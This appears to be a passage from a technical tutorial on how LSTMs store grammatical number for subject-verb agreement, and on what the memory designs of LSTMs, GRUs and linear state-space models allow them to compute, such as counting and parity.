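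Two shortcuts don't use $d$. Copying the number of the latest noun fails here because "cars" is plural, but copying the number of the first noun works. Lakretz and colleagues generated most of their test sentences from templates like this one, where the subject is always the first noun, so a network could score well on them with either the full algorithm or the first-noun shortcut. Evidence for $d$ has to come from inside the network or from other kinds of sentence.

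### Removing one unit at a time

Lakretz and colleagues ablated each of the 1,300 units, one at a time, and measured how often the network still preferred the correct verb form. They used 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Only ablating unit 776 or unit 988 consistently reduced accuracy to around chance (50 per cent) when the interfering noun differed in number from the subject.

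| Sentence type | All units (%) | Without unit 776 (%) | Without unit 988 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | little change | little change |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | little change | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | little change |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | little change |

"Little change" means a loss of less than 10 per cent. Lakretz and colleagues call unit 776 the plural unit because removing it harms performance only on sentences with plural subjects, and they call unit 988 the singular unit because removing it harms performance only on sentences with singular subjects.

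Ablating any single unit had little effect on accuracy when the verb came right after the subject or after one or two adverbs, as in "the boy most probably greets". But in sentences like "the boys openly and deliberately greet", which have three words between subject and verb, ablating unit 776 reduced accuracy from 99.3 to 79.2 per cent, even though none of those words is a noun.

### How the two units hold the number

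In the earlier worked example, a single unit stored a positive value for a singular subject and a negative one for a plural subject. The real network uses two units, and both store negative values. At a singular subject, the forget gate of unit 988 shuts, which clears the cell, and its input gate opens, which writes a negative value. At a plural subject, the input gate stays nearly shut, so little enters the cell. Unit 776 does the reverse, storing a negative value at a plural subject and little at a singular one.

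After that, the gates of both units work much like those in the example. They keep the stored value past "cars" and release it when the verb is due. The weights from unit 988 to singular verb forms are negative, so a negative value from the unit raises the scores of those forms.

The input gate stays partly open at the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this may help with compound nouns such as "school boys", where the second noun determines the number. The partly open gate would also explain why the stored value falls below −1. The candidate always lies between −1 and 1, so it takes at least two steps to bring an empty cell below −1.

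### What controls the gates

The two number units hold $n$, but their gates have to respond to "boy" and not to "cars", so something in the network must serve as $d$. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure. They labelled each word with the number of phrases still open at that point. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", this count rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". Since the count tends to rise with a word's position, they chose sentences in which count and position were uncorrelated.

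A linear probe of the hidden state accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in this number, and a small set of units had unusually large weights in the probe. Ablating these units together made the network less accurate on sentences with an interfering noun, compared with ablating random groups of the same size. (In one of the five comparisons the difference was only marginally significant.)

In one of them, unit 1150, the cell value rises from the subject onwards and drops abruptly after the subject's verb. This happens even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between the two.

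The weights from unit 1150 to the gates of the number units are among the most extreme in the network. The table shows how many standard deviations each one is from the average incoming weight.

| From unit 1150 to | Forget gate | Input gate |
|---|---|---|
| Plural unit 776 | 8.1 | −16.2 |
| Singular unit 988 | 11.2 | −7.2 |

Unit 1150 acts on the number units as the algorithm requires of $d$. While it is positive, it pushes their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so they keep their stored values and take in nothing new. When it turns negative at the end of the dependency, it pushes all four gates the other way, which prepares the number units for the next subject.

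The number units are also connected to each other, with positive weights to both the input and the forget gates. A number unit is negative when it holds something, so it pushes the other unit's gates shut, and the other unit can then neither write a value nor keep one. Both units are therefore unlikely to be active at once.

This is the most complete part of the explanation, but it has two gaps. Lakretz and colleagues ablated each unit individually, including unit 1150, and accuracy fell to around chance only when they removed one of the two number units. If unit 1150 alone controlled the gates, removing it should have reduced accuracy about as much, so other units must help control them. Lakretz and colleagues also don't explain how unit 1150 distinguishes a subject from another noun.

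### A second code for the latest noun

Since removing the number units hardly affects short sentences, the network must also store number somewhere else. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the subject's number from all the other units when the subject appears, then applied the same probe at later words. They scored the probe by the area under the curve, which is 1 if it always ranks plural cases above singular ones, 0.5 if its ranking is no better than chance, and 0 if it always ranks them in the wrong order.

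In sentences like "the boy near the cars", the score stayed fairly high up to the second "the" and then fell to about 0 at "cars". It fell that low because the units then held the number of "cars", which in these sentences is always the opposite of the subject's. Probes that read only one of the two number units remained accurate throughout.

Ten units in the second layer follow the latest noun in this way and have output weights that separate singular from plural verbs. Ablating all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random groups of ten did, based on 1,000 such groups.

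The network therefore runs the full algorithm and the latest-noun shortcut in parallel, and its output layer adds the results. When the latest noun has the same number as the subject, the shortcut supports the right answer. This fits the ablation results, where removing the plural unit causes a 44-point drop in "the boys near the car" but only a 21-point drop in "the boys near the cars".

### Reading the number at every step

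Giulianelli and colleagues compared Wikipedia sentences where the network preferred the correct verb form with those where it preferred the wrong one. They trained probes to predict the verb's number from the hidden state, the cell state and each of the three gates in both layers. The second layer's cell state gave the best results. Averaged over all words, the probe was right 91 per cent of the time on sentences the network got right and 65 per cent of the time on those it got wrong.

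Giulianelli and colleagues then took sentences with the subject at position 0, an interfering noun at position 3 and the verb at position 6. They trained a separate probe for each position and tested every probe at every position. If the network stored the number in the same form throughout, a probe trained at one position would work at all the others. In sentences the network got right, the probes from positions 1 to 5 worked well at one another's positions, but the probes from the subject and the verb worked poorly at other positions. They concluded that the network represents number in at least two ways, a short-lived one around the subject and a stable one between the subject and the verb.

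This agrees well with the unit-level account. Just after the network reads a noun, many units respond to its number, including those that track the most recent noun, and a probe trained at that point will rely on all of them. A probe can work throughout the middle of the sentence only if it relies on a code that later nouns don't overwrite.

In sentences the network got wrong, the probes were less accurate at the subject and the word after it, before any interfering noun. After the interfering noun, their accuracy fell below chance. This suggests that the state now contained the wrong number, since a probe with no information would be right about half the time. Giulianelli and colleagues instead interpret it as a complete loss of information.

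They also tested whether the network uses what the probes detect. They paused the network after the subject, applied the probes to the hidden and cell states of both layers, and shifted the activations slightly to bring each probe's prediction closer to the correct number. The network then processed the rest of the sentence normally.

| Test sentences | Without the shift (%) | With the shift (%) |
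|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1 | 85.4 |
| Nonsense versions | 70.7 | 75.6 |

In the nonsense versions, random words of the same grammatical type replace the original words, so meaning doesn't help predict the verb. The effect lasted to the end of the sentence and spread to the gates, which the researchers had not changed directly. The shift changed the network's predictions of other words only slightly.

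Both gains are small in absolute terms. The first is three more correct answers on the 41 original sentences, 35 instead of 32, and the second is 18 more out of 369. The method also requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can test what the network uses but is not a way to improve it. Giulianelli and colleagues report no control in which they shifted the state towards the wrong number or in a random direction. Still, a small change at the subject altered the choice of verb several words later, which is better evidence that the network uses this information than the accuracy of the probes alone.

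### Why does the network choose the wrong verb?

Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that in these cases the network often stores the number badly from the start. Lakretz and colleagues observed that the two number units are almost always right, even when the network prefers the wrong verb, and suggested that the units that follow the latest noun outweigh them. They describe this as a qualitative observation and give no figures.

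The shift at the subject could have succeeded either by repairing a badly stored number or by strengthening a correct one enough to outweigh the latest noun.

The probes don't settle it either. Each one takes a whole layer as input and combines the two number units with the layer's other units, so its prediction can be wrong even when the number units encode the correct number.

The groups also used different sentences. Lakretz and colleagues built theirs from 20 common nouns such as "boy", whose number is obvious. Wikipedia contains nouns whose number is harder to recognise, such as "series" and "data", and the network may store their number badly when it reads the subject. Each explanation could be correct for different sentences.

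One of Giulianelli and colleagues' examples favours their account. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network slightly preferred "suggest" to "suggests", and the shift at "estimate" reversed the preference. The phrase contains no plural noun that could have outweighed "estimate", unless the network treats "2003" as one. But the preference was so slight that the network's general tendency to favour the more common verb form could also have caused it.

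A study of Basque offers indirect support for the other account. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg, 2018) trained an LSTM that reads in both directions to restore missing noun endings, which mark number and grammatical role. A probe identified the correct number in 74.7 per cent of cases where the network chose the wrong ending, compared with 95.0 per cent where it chose the right one. The correct number was therefore often present but unused. However, the task and the network were different, and the probe had two hidden layers of its own. Always guessing the more common number would also have been right for 67.3 per cent of the words the network got right.

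A direct comparison is possible because the output layer is linear. The difference between the scores of the two verb forms is

$$\sum_i (E_{\text{greets},i} - E_{\text{greet},i})\,h_i + (b_{\text{greets}} - b_{\text{greet}})$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden value of unit $i$ in the second layer and $b$ is a constant for each word. A researcher can add up the terms for the two number units, the ten units that follow the latest noun, the other 638 units and the constants. If the latest noun outweighs the subject, the first total should favour the right verb in most errors and the second should favour the wrong one by more. If the network stores the number badly from the start, the first total should be close to zero or favour the wrong verb, and the number units' cells should already hold the wrong value just after the subject.

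An interchange intervention could then test the cause of an error. Suppose the network wrongly prefers "greet" after "the boy near the cars". Just before the verb, the researcher could replace the values of the ten units with their values from "the boy near the car". If the latest noun caused the error, the replacement should correct it. If the network had stored the wrong number at "boy", the error should usually remain.

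### Do other networks develop number units?

Lakretz and colleagues report that their main findings also held for networks with other random starting weights and settings. They later ran a larger replication in Italian, described in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020). They examined a network from Gulordava and colleagues and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights.

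Number was again concentrated in a few units, though less so than in English. Removing the most important unit of the original Italian network reduced accuracy on plural subjects with a singular interfering noun from 94 to 75 per cent. Removing a single unit did not reduce accuracy to chance in any of the 20 networks. Removing the top two was enough on average, and no network required removing more than three.

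In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit had the same gate pattern as in English. In seven of these, it stored both singular and plural, with opposite signs, like the unit in the worked example. The networks also had a few units that carried grammatical gender from a noun to an adjective. On average, removing three of these units brought accuracy close to chance.

No independent group appears to have repeated the unit-by-unit analysis on another LSTM. Later work on agreement has mostly studied transformers. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) found that models use one of two mechanisms, depending on the sentence's structure. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found that models that predict the next word share agreement neurons across languages.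 *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) reports that different kinds of agreement also share units. These results suggest that agreement often depends on specialised units, but they don't test the LSTM mechanism, because transformers have no cell state or forget gates.

### Two subjects at once

If a network has only a few units for carrying number over a distance, it should have trouble when it needs to carry two numbers at the same time. The Italian study tested this with sentences that contain two subjects and two verbs. (The examples are translations.)

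In "the son says that the friend next to the boys knows", the first verb comes before the second subject, so the number units can finish with "son" before they store "friend". In "the son that the girls next to the father love avoids", the network reads "girls" before it reaches the verb for "son". The number units are still storing the number of "son" and their input gates are shut, so the study predicted that the network would get the outer verb, "avoids", right and the inner verb, "love", wrong. It made no firm prediction for "the son that the girls love avoids", because the inner verb comes straight after its subject and the units that track the most recent noun might be enough.

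The results matched the predictions. The network made almost no errors when one dependency followed the other. In the nested sentences with a long inner dependency, it did well on the outer verb, but when the two subjects differed in number, it usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, so its accuracy on that verb was below chance. When the inner dependency was short, its accuracy on the inner verb was above chance.

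Nested sentences are rare in ordinary text, so poor performance on them would not alone be strong evidence for the mechanism. But the mechanism also correctly predicted that the network would do worse on the inner verb, even though that verb is closer to its subject. The clearest evidence comes from sentences where the noun just before the inner verb has the same number as the inner subject, because the latest-noun code then favours the right answer and cannot cause the error.

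These sentences are also evidence against simple shortcuts. A network that always used the first noun would fail on the second verb of "the son says that the friends next to the boy know". A network that stored the first noun only until the next verb would lose the outer subject's number at the inner verb. The main Italian number unit holds that number until the outer verb.

The network's algorithm uses a memory for one number, not a stack that could hold both. Testing only on sentences with one dependency could not have revealed this, because both algorithms give the same answers on those sentences.

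The study then tested 61 native Italian speakers on detecting violations in similar sentences, including verbs with the wrong number. They too made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one when the verbs' subjects differed in number. Unlike the network, they stayed above chance on the inner verb of the long nested sentences, though only barely ($p = 0.028$), and a longer inner dependency did not make them significantly worse.

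Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people may have a similar mechanism with slightly more capacity, enough for two long dependencies but not three. The similarity in errors is weak evidence for this, since many kinds of limited memory would make inner dependencies harder. The tasks also differed, with the network predicting a verb and the people detecting a wrong one.

### Is singular the default?

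Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found that the English network, unlike the algorithm, treats singular and plural differently. They split every hidden and cell value into the part that comes from a chosen source, such as the subject, and the part that comes from everything else, and carried this split through the LSTM equations. Because the output layer is linear, the score of each verb form splits the same way. They could then see which form the network would prefer if only one source counted.

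The table shows how often the preferred form was correct for sentences like "the boy near the car greets". "Biases" are the gates' and candidates' constants, which are the same for every sentence.

| Subject, interfering noun | Whole network (%) | Subject only (%) | Biases only (%) | Subject without biases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
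| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

The biases almost always favour the singular verb, whatever the subject. Without the biases, a plural subject is still enough for the network to choose the plural verb, but a singular subject is much less decisive. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network predicts a singular verb by default and a plural verb only when there is explicit evidence for one.

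The exact figures depend on how the method divides credit when several inputs pass through the same non-linear function. An earlier version, which treated the biases differently, gave 14.3 per cent instead of 60.5 for the second row of the last column, but the singular default appeared in both versions.

Frequency doesn't explain this default, because the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common in the training text as the singular ones. English plural verbs look like infinitives, so a form such as "greet" is common in places where no agreement is involved. Lakretz and colleagues suggested that this difference in frequency makes singular subjects harder to carry past a plural noun (87.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.0 for the reverse). The constants in the output layer also favour plural forms. The network has to counteract this when a verb follows a singular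 subject, which may be why the recurrent layers favour the singular.

Removing unit 988 reduced the English network's accuracy from 87.2 to 54.2 per cent, although a network that simply fell back on the singular should hardly need that unit. The default may depend partly on unit 988 itself, since its gates and candidate have biases too. Repeating the analysis of biases with the unit removed would test this.

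The Italian networks show the default more clearly. When the researchers removed more of the top units, accuracy on plural subjects with a singular interfering noun fell to about 10 per cent, so the networks nearly always chose the singular. They remained significantly more accurate on singular subjects with a plural interfering noun. If the networks had been following the latest noun instead of defaulting to the singular, accuracy should have fallen equally on both kinds of sentence.

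Storing the subject's number is the same algorithm as storing whether the subject was plural and defaulting to the singular otherwise, because both have the same two states and updates. They differ in how the network implements the two states, and so in what happens when it loses the stored value.

### How much can ablation show?

Ablation revealed the number units, but it can miss a variable that the network stores more than once, because removing one copy leaves the others. For example, removing any single unit did not affect the easy sentences, but removing ten together did. Testing every possible group of units is not feasible, so the Italian study ranked the units by their individual effects and removed them in that order. This method could still miss two units that each compensate fully for the loss of the other.

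Ablation can also put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. When the subject is plural, unit 776 normally holds a negative value and unit 988 holds a value near zero. With unit 776 fixed at zero, neither unit indicates a number, which would rarely occur between a subject and its verb. The network's output may then depend on how it responds to an unfamiliar state. Fixing unit 776 at zero throughout the sentence also removes its influence on the gates of unit 988 and other units.

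Copying the cell values of both number units from "the boys near the car" into "the boy near the car" would avoid much of this problem, because each unit would hold a value it normally takes. If the two units hold the number, the copy should make the network more likely to predict "greet". The units that track the latest noun's number would still favour "greets", so the size of the change would also help show how the two codes combine. The English study does not report such a test.

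A broader objection is that even a reliable ablation shows only that a part is necessary, not what it does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this on a simulated MOS 6502, the processor of several early home computers. Engineers understand this chip completely, so researchers can check any conclusion about it. Jonas and Kording disabled its transistors one at a time and recorded whether each of three video games would still start.

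Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling certain others stopped only one game. A researcher would be wrong to call one of these the "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and one game may happen to need an operation that the others do not.

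*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes the same point with the story of a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred hammer-damaged computers and studies the few that have trouble only with their display. She learns that the display needs the video card to work, but she doesn't learn how the computer works. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador said in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* that the transistor experiment points to a core problem in his field.

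Others questioned the comparison. A Slashdot commenter quoted the machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux as saying the 6502 is about as different from a brain as it could be. An anonymous commenter in MetaFilter's *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016) argued that it would be fairer to damage the program in memory than the processor. A processor runs whatever program it receives, so most of its parts serve every game. An LSTM has no separate program. The weights of its units hold what it learned in training, so a number unit is more like a variable in a program than like a transistor.

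Jonas and Kording say that their experiment might have been more informative if they could have isolated a single function, for example by having the chip repeat the same calculation. The agreement test comes close to this because its sentences differ only in whether their nouns are singular or plural, and it measures the network's choice between two forms of the same verb. General damage to the network's processing of English would affect both singular and plural subjects, but damage to a number unit affects only one of them.

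The stronger reply is that evidence besides ablation supports the account of the number units. With ablation alone, "plural unit" might be as misleading a name as "Donkey Kong transistor". But in the English study, the gates of these units also open and close when the algorithm requires, their output weights favour the right verb forms, and unit 1150 has the weights needed to control them. In Italian, the same kind of mechanism led to a correct prediction about sentences that the researchers had not used to find the units. The evidence is weakest for unit 1150, and comes mainly from its activity and weights. A direct test would be to force it to a negative value just before "cars", which should make the number units start to clear their contents and take in the plural.

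## Which algorithms does the design of the memory rule out?

The Italian agreement networks could carry only one grammatical number over a distance, which was not enough for nested sentences. A researcher can work out what a task requires of the memory before examining any trained network. For example, two verbs must follow "the son that the girls". Each subject could have been singular or plural, so there are four combinations, each requiring a different pair of verb forms. If two combinations left a network in the same state, it would make the same predictions after both and be wrong about at least one. The state therefore needs at least four distinguishable values, whatever the weights are.

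The argument works for any task. A network must distinguish two prefixes, or beginnings of a sequence, if some continuation has a different right answer after each. If there are $n$ prefixes and the network must distinguish every pair, its state must take at least $n$ distinguishable values. If prefixes that need not be distinguished are grouped together and the number of groups is finite, then by the Myhill–Nerode theorem a finite-state machine with one state per group can do the task.

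Computing parity requires storing only one of two values. It is harder to check that a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, written $a^n b^n$. Adding "bb" to "aa" gives a valid string, but adding it to "aaa" doesn't, so a network has to distinguish these prefixes. The same is true of any two different numbers of a's, so the task needs a separate state for each number, and no finite-state machine can do it for all lengths.

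The counting argument holds for every possible state map, unlike a failed probe. But the number of possible states is rarely small enough to rule out an algorithm. The English network's state has 2,600 numbers at 32 bits each, which gives $2^{83,200}$ possible combinations. The update rule usually sets the limits that matter, because it determines which of these combinations the network can reach and keep distinct.

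### Nested brackets

Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, extended the counting argument to brackets of $k$ types, nested at most $m$ deep. A network must remember which brackets are open and in what order, and there are $k^m$ possible lists of $m$ open brackets. With $d$ units of $p$ bits each, the network has at most $2^{dp}$ states, so

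$$2^{dp} \geq k^m \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \geq \frac{m \log_2 k}{p}$$

They also designed an LSTM by hand that needs $3m\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - m$ units, which is within a constant factor of the bound. For 100,000 types of bracket nested three deep, it needs 150 units. An older construction, with a separate unit for every possible list, would need about $10^{20}$.

The hand-designed LSTM keeps a stack in its cells, which form $m$ slots. At an opening bracket, the input gate opens only for the first empty slot. At a closing bracket, the forget gate clears the last full slot. The output gate exposes only the top of the stack, which determines which closing bracket can come next.

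For two grammatical numbers nested two deep, the formula gives four units, though a network would need others to recognise subjects and clauses. The agreement networks had far more than four, so lack of space doesn't explain why they had no stack. Nested sentences are rare in ordinary text, so training may have done little to produce one.

The bound also doesn't determine how a network organises what it stores. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, proved that a two-layer network of another design can handle the same brackets without a stack, using memory that grows at the same rate. The first layer counts how deep each bracket is, and the second stores the latest open bracket at each depth.

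Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs of the size their formula gives on strings with up to 128 types of bracket and a depth of three or five. On strings up to twice as long as those in training, the networks closed brackets with an error below $10^{-4}$. For the larger settings, the training strings contained only a small fraction of the possible lists, so the networks can't have learned each list as an unrelated state. These results don't show whether the networks kept a stack or a record by depth.

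### Counting up and down

An LSTM can handle $a^n b^n$ with one cell. If the forget and input gates are both 1, the update becomes $c_t = c_{t-1} + g_t$. The candidate $g_t$ is 1 at an "a" and −1 at a "b", so the cell holds the number of a's minus the number of b's.

| Symbol read | Candidate $g$ | Cell $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 2 |
| a | 1 | 3 |
| b | −1 | 2 |
| b | −1 | 1 |

One more "b" would bring the cell to 0 and complete the string.

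A GRU can't do this because its new state is a weighted average of the candidate and the old state, so it always stays between −1 and 1 as they do. The unit could count upwards by halving its value at every "a", but the values would soon be too close together to distinguish. It would also have to double its value to count down, which the update doesn't allow. A simple recurrent network has a similar problem because the tanh keeps every new value between −1 and 1.

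Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, concluded from this that LSTMs are strictly more powerful than GRUs when precision is finite. Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, quantified the difference by letting all the weights grow without limit. Every gate then becomes 0 or 1, and every candidate becomes −1 or 1. After $n$ steps, an LSTM cell can hold any whole number from $-n$ to $n$, so $k$ cells can hold at most $(2n+1)^k$ combinations of values. A GRU unit can hold only −1, 0 or 1, so $k$ units can hold at most $3^k$ combinations, however long the input is.

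These results depend on what finite precision means. The LSTM has an advantage only if its count can grow without limit. If every unit has a fixed number of bits, as Hewitt and colleagues assume, an LSTM is a finite-state machine too. In practice, this limit hardly matters, because a 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million. For infinite precision, *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that GRUs are at least as powerful as a machine with an unlimited stack, if their weights can also be infinite and their output layer is non-linear.

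A GRU can still count over a limited range. For example, the arithmetic GRU keeps a running total of nine numbers between −10 and 10, which has only 181 possible values.

Merrill's count for the LSTM also rules out any algorithm that reverses binary strings of arbitrary length. The network would have to distinguish $2^n$ strings of length $n$, but $k$ cells allow only about $(2n+1)^k$ combinations, which is fewer once $n$ is large enough. An LSTM with ten units, trained on strings of about 10 symbols, was right only 51.6 per cent of the time on strings of about 50. The bound doesn't explain this failure, because at that length ten cells allow about $10^{20}$ combinations and the task needs only about $10^{15}$. Adding attention removes the bound by giving the network access to all its earlier states, but it raised accuracy on the longer strings only to 51.7 per cent.

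### How trained networks count

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to recognise $a^n b^n$, using strings with $n$ up to 100. Their plots show that some of the LSTM's cells acted as counters, clearly rising at each "a" and falling at each "b". For $a^n b^n c^n$, the LSTM used two such counters. The GRU had no clear counters.

The LSTM classified $a^n b^n$ correctly up to $n = 256$. Beyond that, it rejected balanced strings and accepted strings with one "b" too many. The GRU started making the same errors at $n = 39$, well within its training range.

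The LSTM fails at long lengths because its gates are not fully open. Weiss and colleagues describe a counter that goes up by 0.99 for each "a" and down by 0.98 for each "b". After 100 a's and 100 b's, it is at 1 instead of 0. If an LSTM fails once this error reaches one half, its two step sizes must match to within about 0.002 for it to work up to $n = 256$. The trained network therefore follows the counting algorithm only approximately.

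Merrill found that GRUs can count much further than this. He trained networks with only two units to predict the next symbol in strings of the form $a^n b^n c$, with $n$ up to 1,000, and tested them on strings with $n$ between 2,000 and 2,200. He then repeated the experiment, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the state at every step.

| Network | Correct predictions without noise (%) | With noise (%) |
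|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 100.0 | 49.9 |
| GRU | 99.9 | 53.9 |
| LSTM | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The results without noise are consistent with the theory, which only rules out counting without limit. If a single GRU unit held the count, 2,200 values would have to fit between −1 and 1, less than 0.001 apart. A computer can distinguish such values, but the noise was about a hundred times larger than the gaps. The theory is therefore better at predicting which networks can count despite noise than which can count at all.

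Merrill suggests that his GRUs did better than those of Weiss and colleagues because predicting every symbol is a better training task than judging whole strings. His test was also more lenient. Its strings have more than 4,000 symbols, so a network with 99.9 per cent accuracy can still make about four mistakes in each. Weiss and colleagues counted being off by one as a failure.

An LSTM can count perfectly, but training may not find the weights that let it. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, set the weights of a three-unit LSTM by hand so that it gave the right probabilities for $a^n b^n$, and it made no mistakes up to $n = 1,500$. The best LSTM they trained made its first mistake at $n = 73$. The training strings went up to $n = 21$ and the validation strings up to $n = 71$, so it failed just past the longest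 strings used to develop it.

More training would not necessarily have helped. When Lan and colleagues varied the weights around the hand-built solution, they found that it was not an optimum of the standard training objective, even with the usual penalties on large weights. These penalties still allow small weights that encode accidental details of the training sample. The hand-built network became an optimum when they instead penalised the number of bits needed to write down the weights, but this penalty changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't be used to minimise it.

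Networks with a single cell have the same trouble with long strings. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) notes that single-cell LSTMs had recognised balanced brackets with 100 per cent accuracy in earlier experiments. But in its own tests, single-cell networks trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generally failed on strings of 1,000.

### Parity in linear recurrent networks

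Many newer recurrent networks, including state-space models such as Mamba, use a linear recurrence:

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + B(x_t)$$

The matrix $A$ and the vector $B$ depend on the current input but not on the old state, whereas an LSTM's gates depend on both. This makes training faster because two steps in a row amount to one multiplication and one addition, so a computer can combine steps 1 and 2 while it combines steps 3 and 4. In Mamba, $A$ is also diagonal, so it multiplies each unit's old value by a separate nonnegative factor and doesn't mix the units.

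Sarrof and colleagues proved that no network with such factors can compute parity for inputs of every length at finite precision, however many layers it has. The reason is easiest to see for one unit that reads only 1s. Its factor $a$ and its increment $b$ are then the same at every step, so

$$h_{t+1} - h_t = a\,(h_t - h_{t-1})$$

If $a$ is not negative, the unit's value never reverses direction. It either settles or keeps growing, while the parity flips at every step. A unit with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ could count the 1s, but the output layer would then have to decide whether an arbitrarily large number is odd, which ordinary output layers can't do reliably.

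Allowing negative factors solves the problem with a single unit, which starts at 1 and follows the rule

$$h_t = (1 - 2x_t)\,h_{t-1}$$

An input of 1 multiplies the state by −1, and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. On the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, the state is −1, 1, 1, −1. With −1 read as odd and 1 as even, the unit computes parity exactly. The factor has to depend on the input, because a factor fixed at −1 would also flip the state at every 0. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) observes that existing state-space models typically lack either input dependence or negative eigenvalues.

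Sarrof and colleagues also found that, among the tasks a finite-state machine can do, networks with non-negative factors can do exactly those that don't involve counting in cycles, called star-free tasks. A factor of 0 erases a value and a factor of 1 keeps it, so these networks can store something, hold it and overwrite it. Remembering whether a subject is singular or plural until the verb appears is a star-free task.

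Their experiments matched the theory. They trained Mamba on 18 tasks for finite-state machines, with strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested it on strings of up to 100. It succeeded on all 11 star-free tasks and did badly on the other seven. LSTMs did all of them perfectly.

In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) extended the proof to networks whose matrices are not diagonal, where the eigenvalues of $A$ take the place of the factors. They then changed the allowed range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] in Mamba and in DeltaNet, whose matrix shrinks or reverses the state along one direction chosen by the input. In the table, 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score. The networks were trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of up to 256.

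| Network | Range | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | [0, 1] | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | [0, 1] | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.971 |

Mamba still does badly at modular arithmetic because the task needs more than real factors. When the input is constant, a single layer with real eigenvalues ends up alternating between at most two values, but counting modulo 3 needs three. A rotation by 120 degrees provides three values, but requires two units that mix. Two successive reflections produce a rotation. DeltaNet can perform one reflection per step when its eigenvalue is −1, and can combine reflections over several steps or layers.

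A reflection can also swap two objects. A one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned to track the order of five objects when each input swapped at most two of them. When each input could rearrange all five, which can take four reflections, no version of DeltaNet or Mamba got whole sequences right beyond a length of 30. *DeltaProduct* (2025) therefore applies several such operations for each input, and its running time grows with their number.

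### Errors that the memory can't correct

The rule $h_t = (1 - 2x_t)h_{t-1}$ is exact, but it does not correct errors in the state. If the state is 1.1 instead of 1, an input of 1 changes it to −1.1, and a second input of 1 changes it back to 1.1. The two-unit parity network would replace a slightly wrong value with exactly 0 or 1 at the next step.

Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, proved that all exact linear solutions have this defect. Their proof considers inputs that should leave every state of the algorithm unchanged, such as two 1s in the parity task. With one unit, the combined effect of these inputs is $h \mapsto \alpha h + \beta$. It has to return both 1 and −1 to themselves:

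$$\alpha + \beta = 1, \qquad -\alpha + \beta = -1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha = 1,\; \beta = 0$$

Any error therefore comes back unchanged. With more units, the same is true in every direction that separates the algorithm's states. A factor slightly smaller than 1 would shrink the errors but also bring the states closer together. In a non-linear network, each state can be an attractor, so small errors disappear while the states stay apart.

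The same reasoning explains why LSTM counters drift. While the forget gate is at 1, the cell adds the candidate to its old value, and reading "ab" should bring any count back to where it started. An error in the count therefore persists. A GRU's squashing prevents it from counting without limit, but helps when the task has only a few states, because it can pull the state back to the right value.

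Chung and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 60 inputs and measured the greatest length, up to 1,000, at which accuracy was at least 90 per cent. For each network, the table gives the better of the one-layer and two-layer results.

| Network | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Order of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 60 | not learned |
| Mamba with negative factors | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
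| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Linear network with input-only gates | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Simple recurrent network (tanh) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

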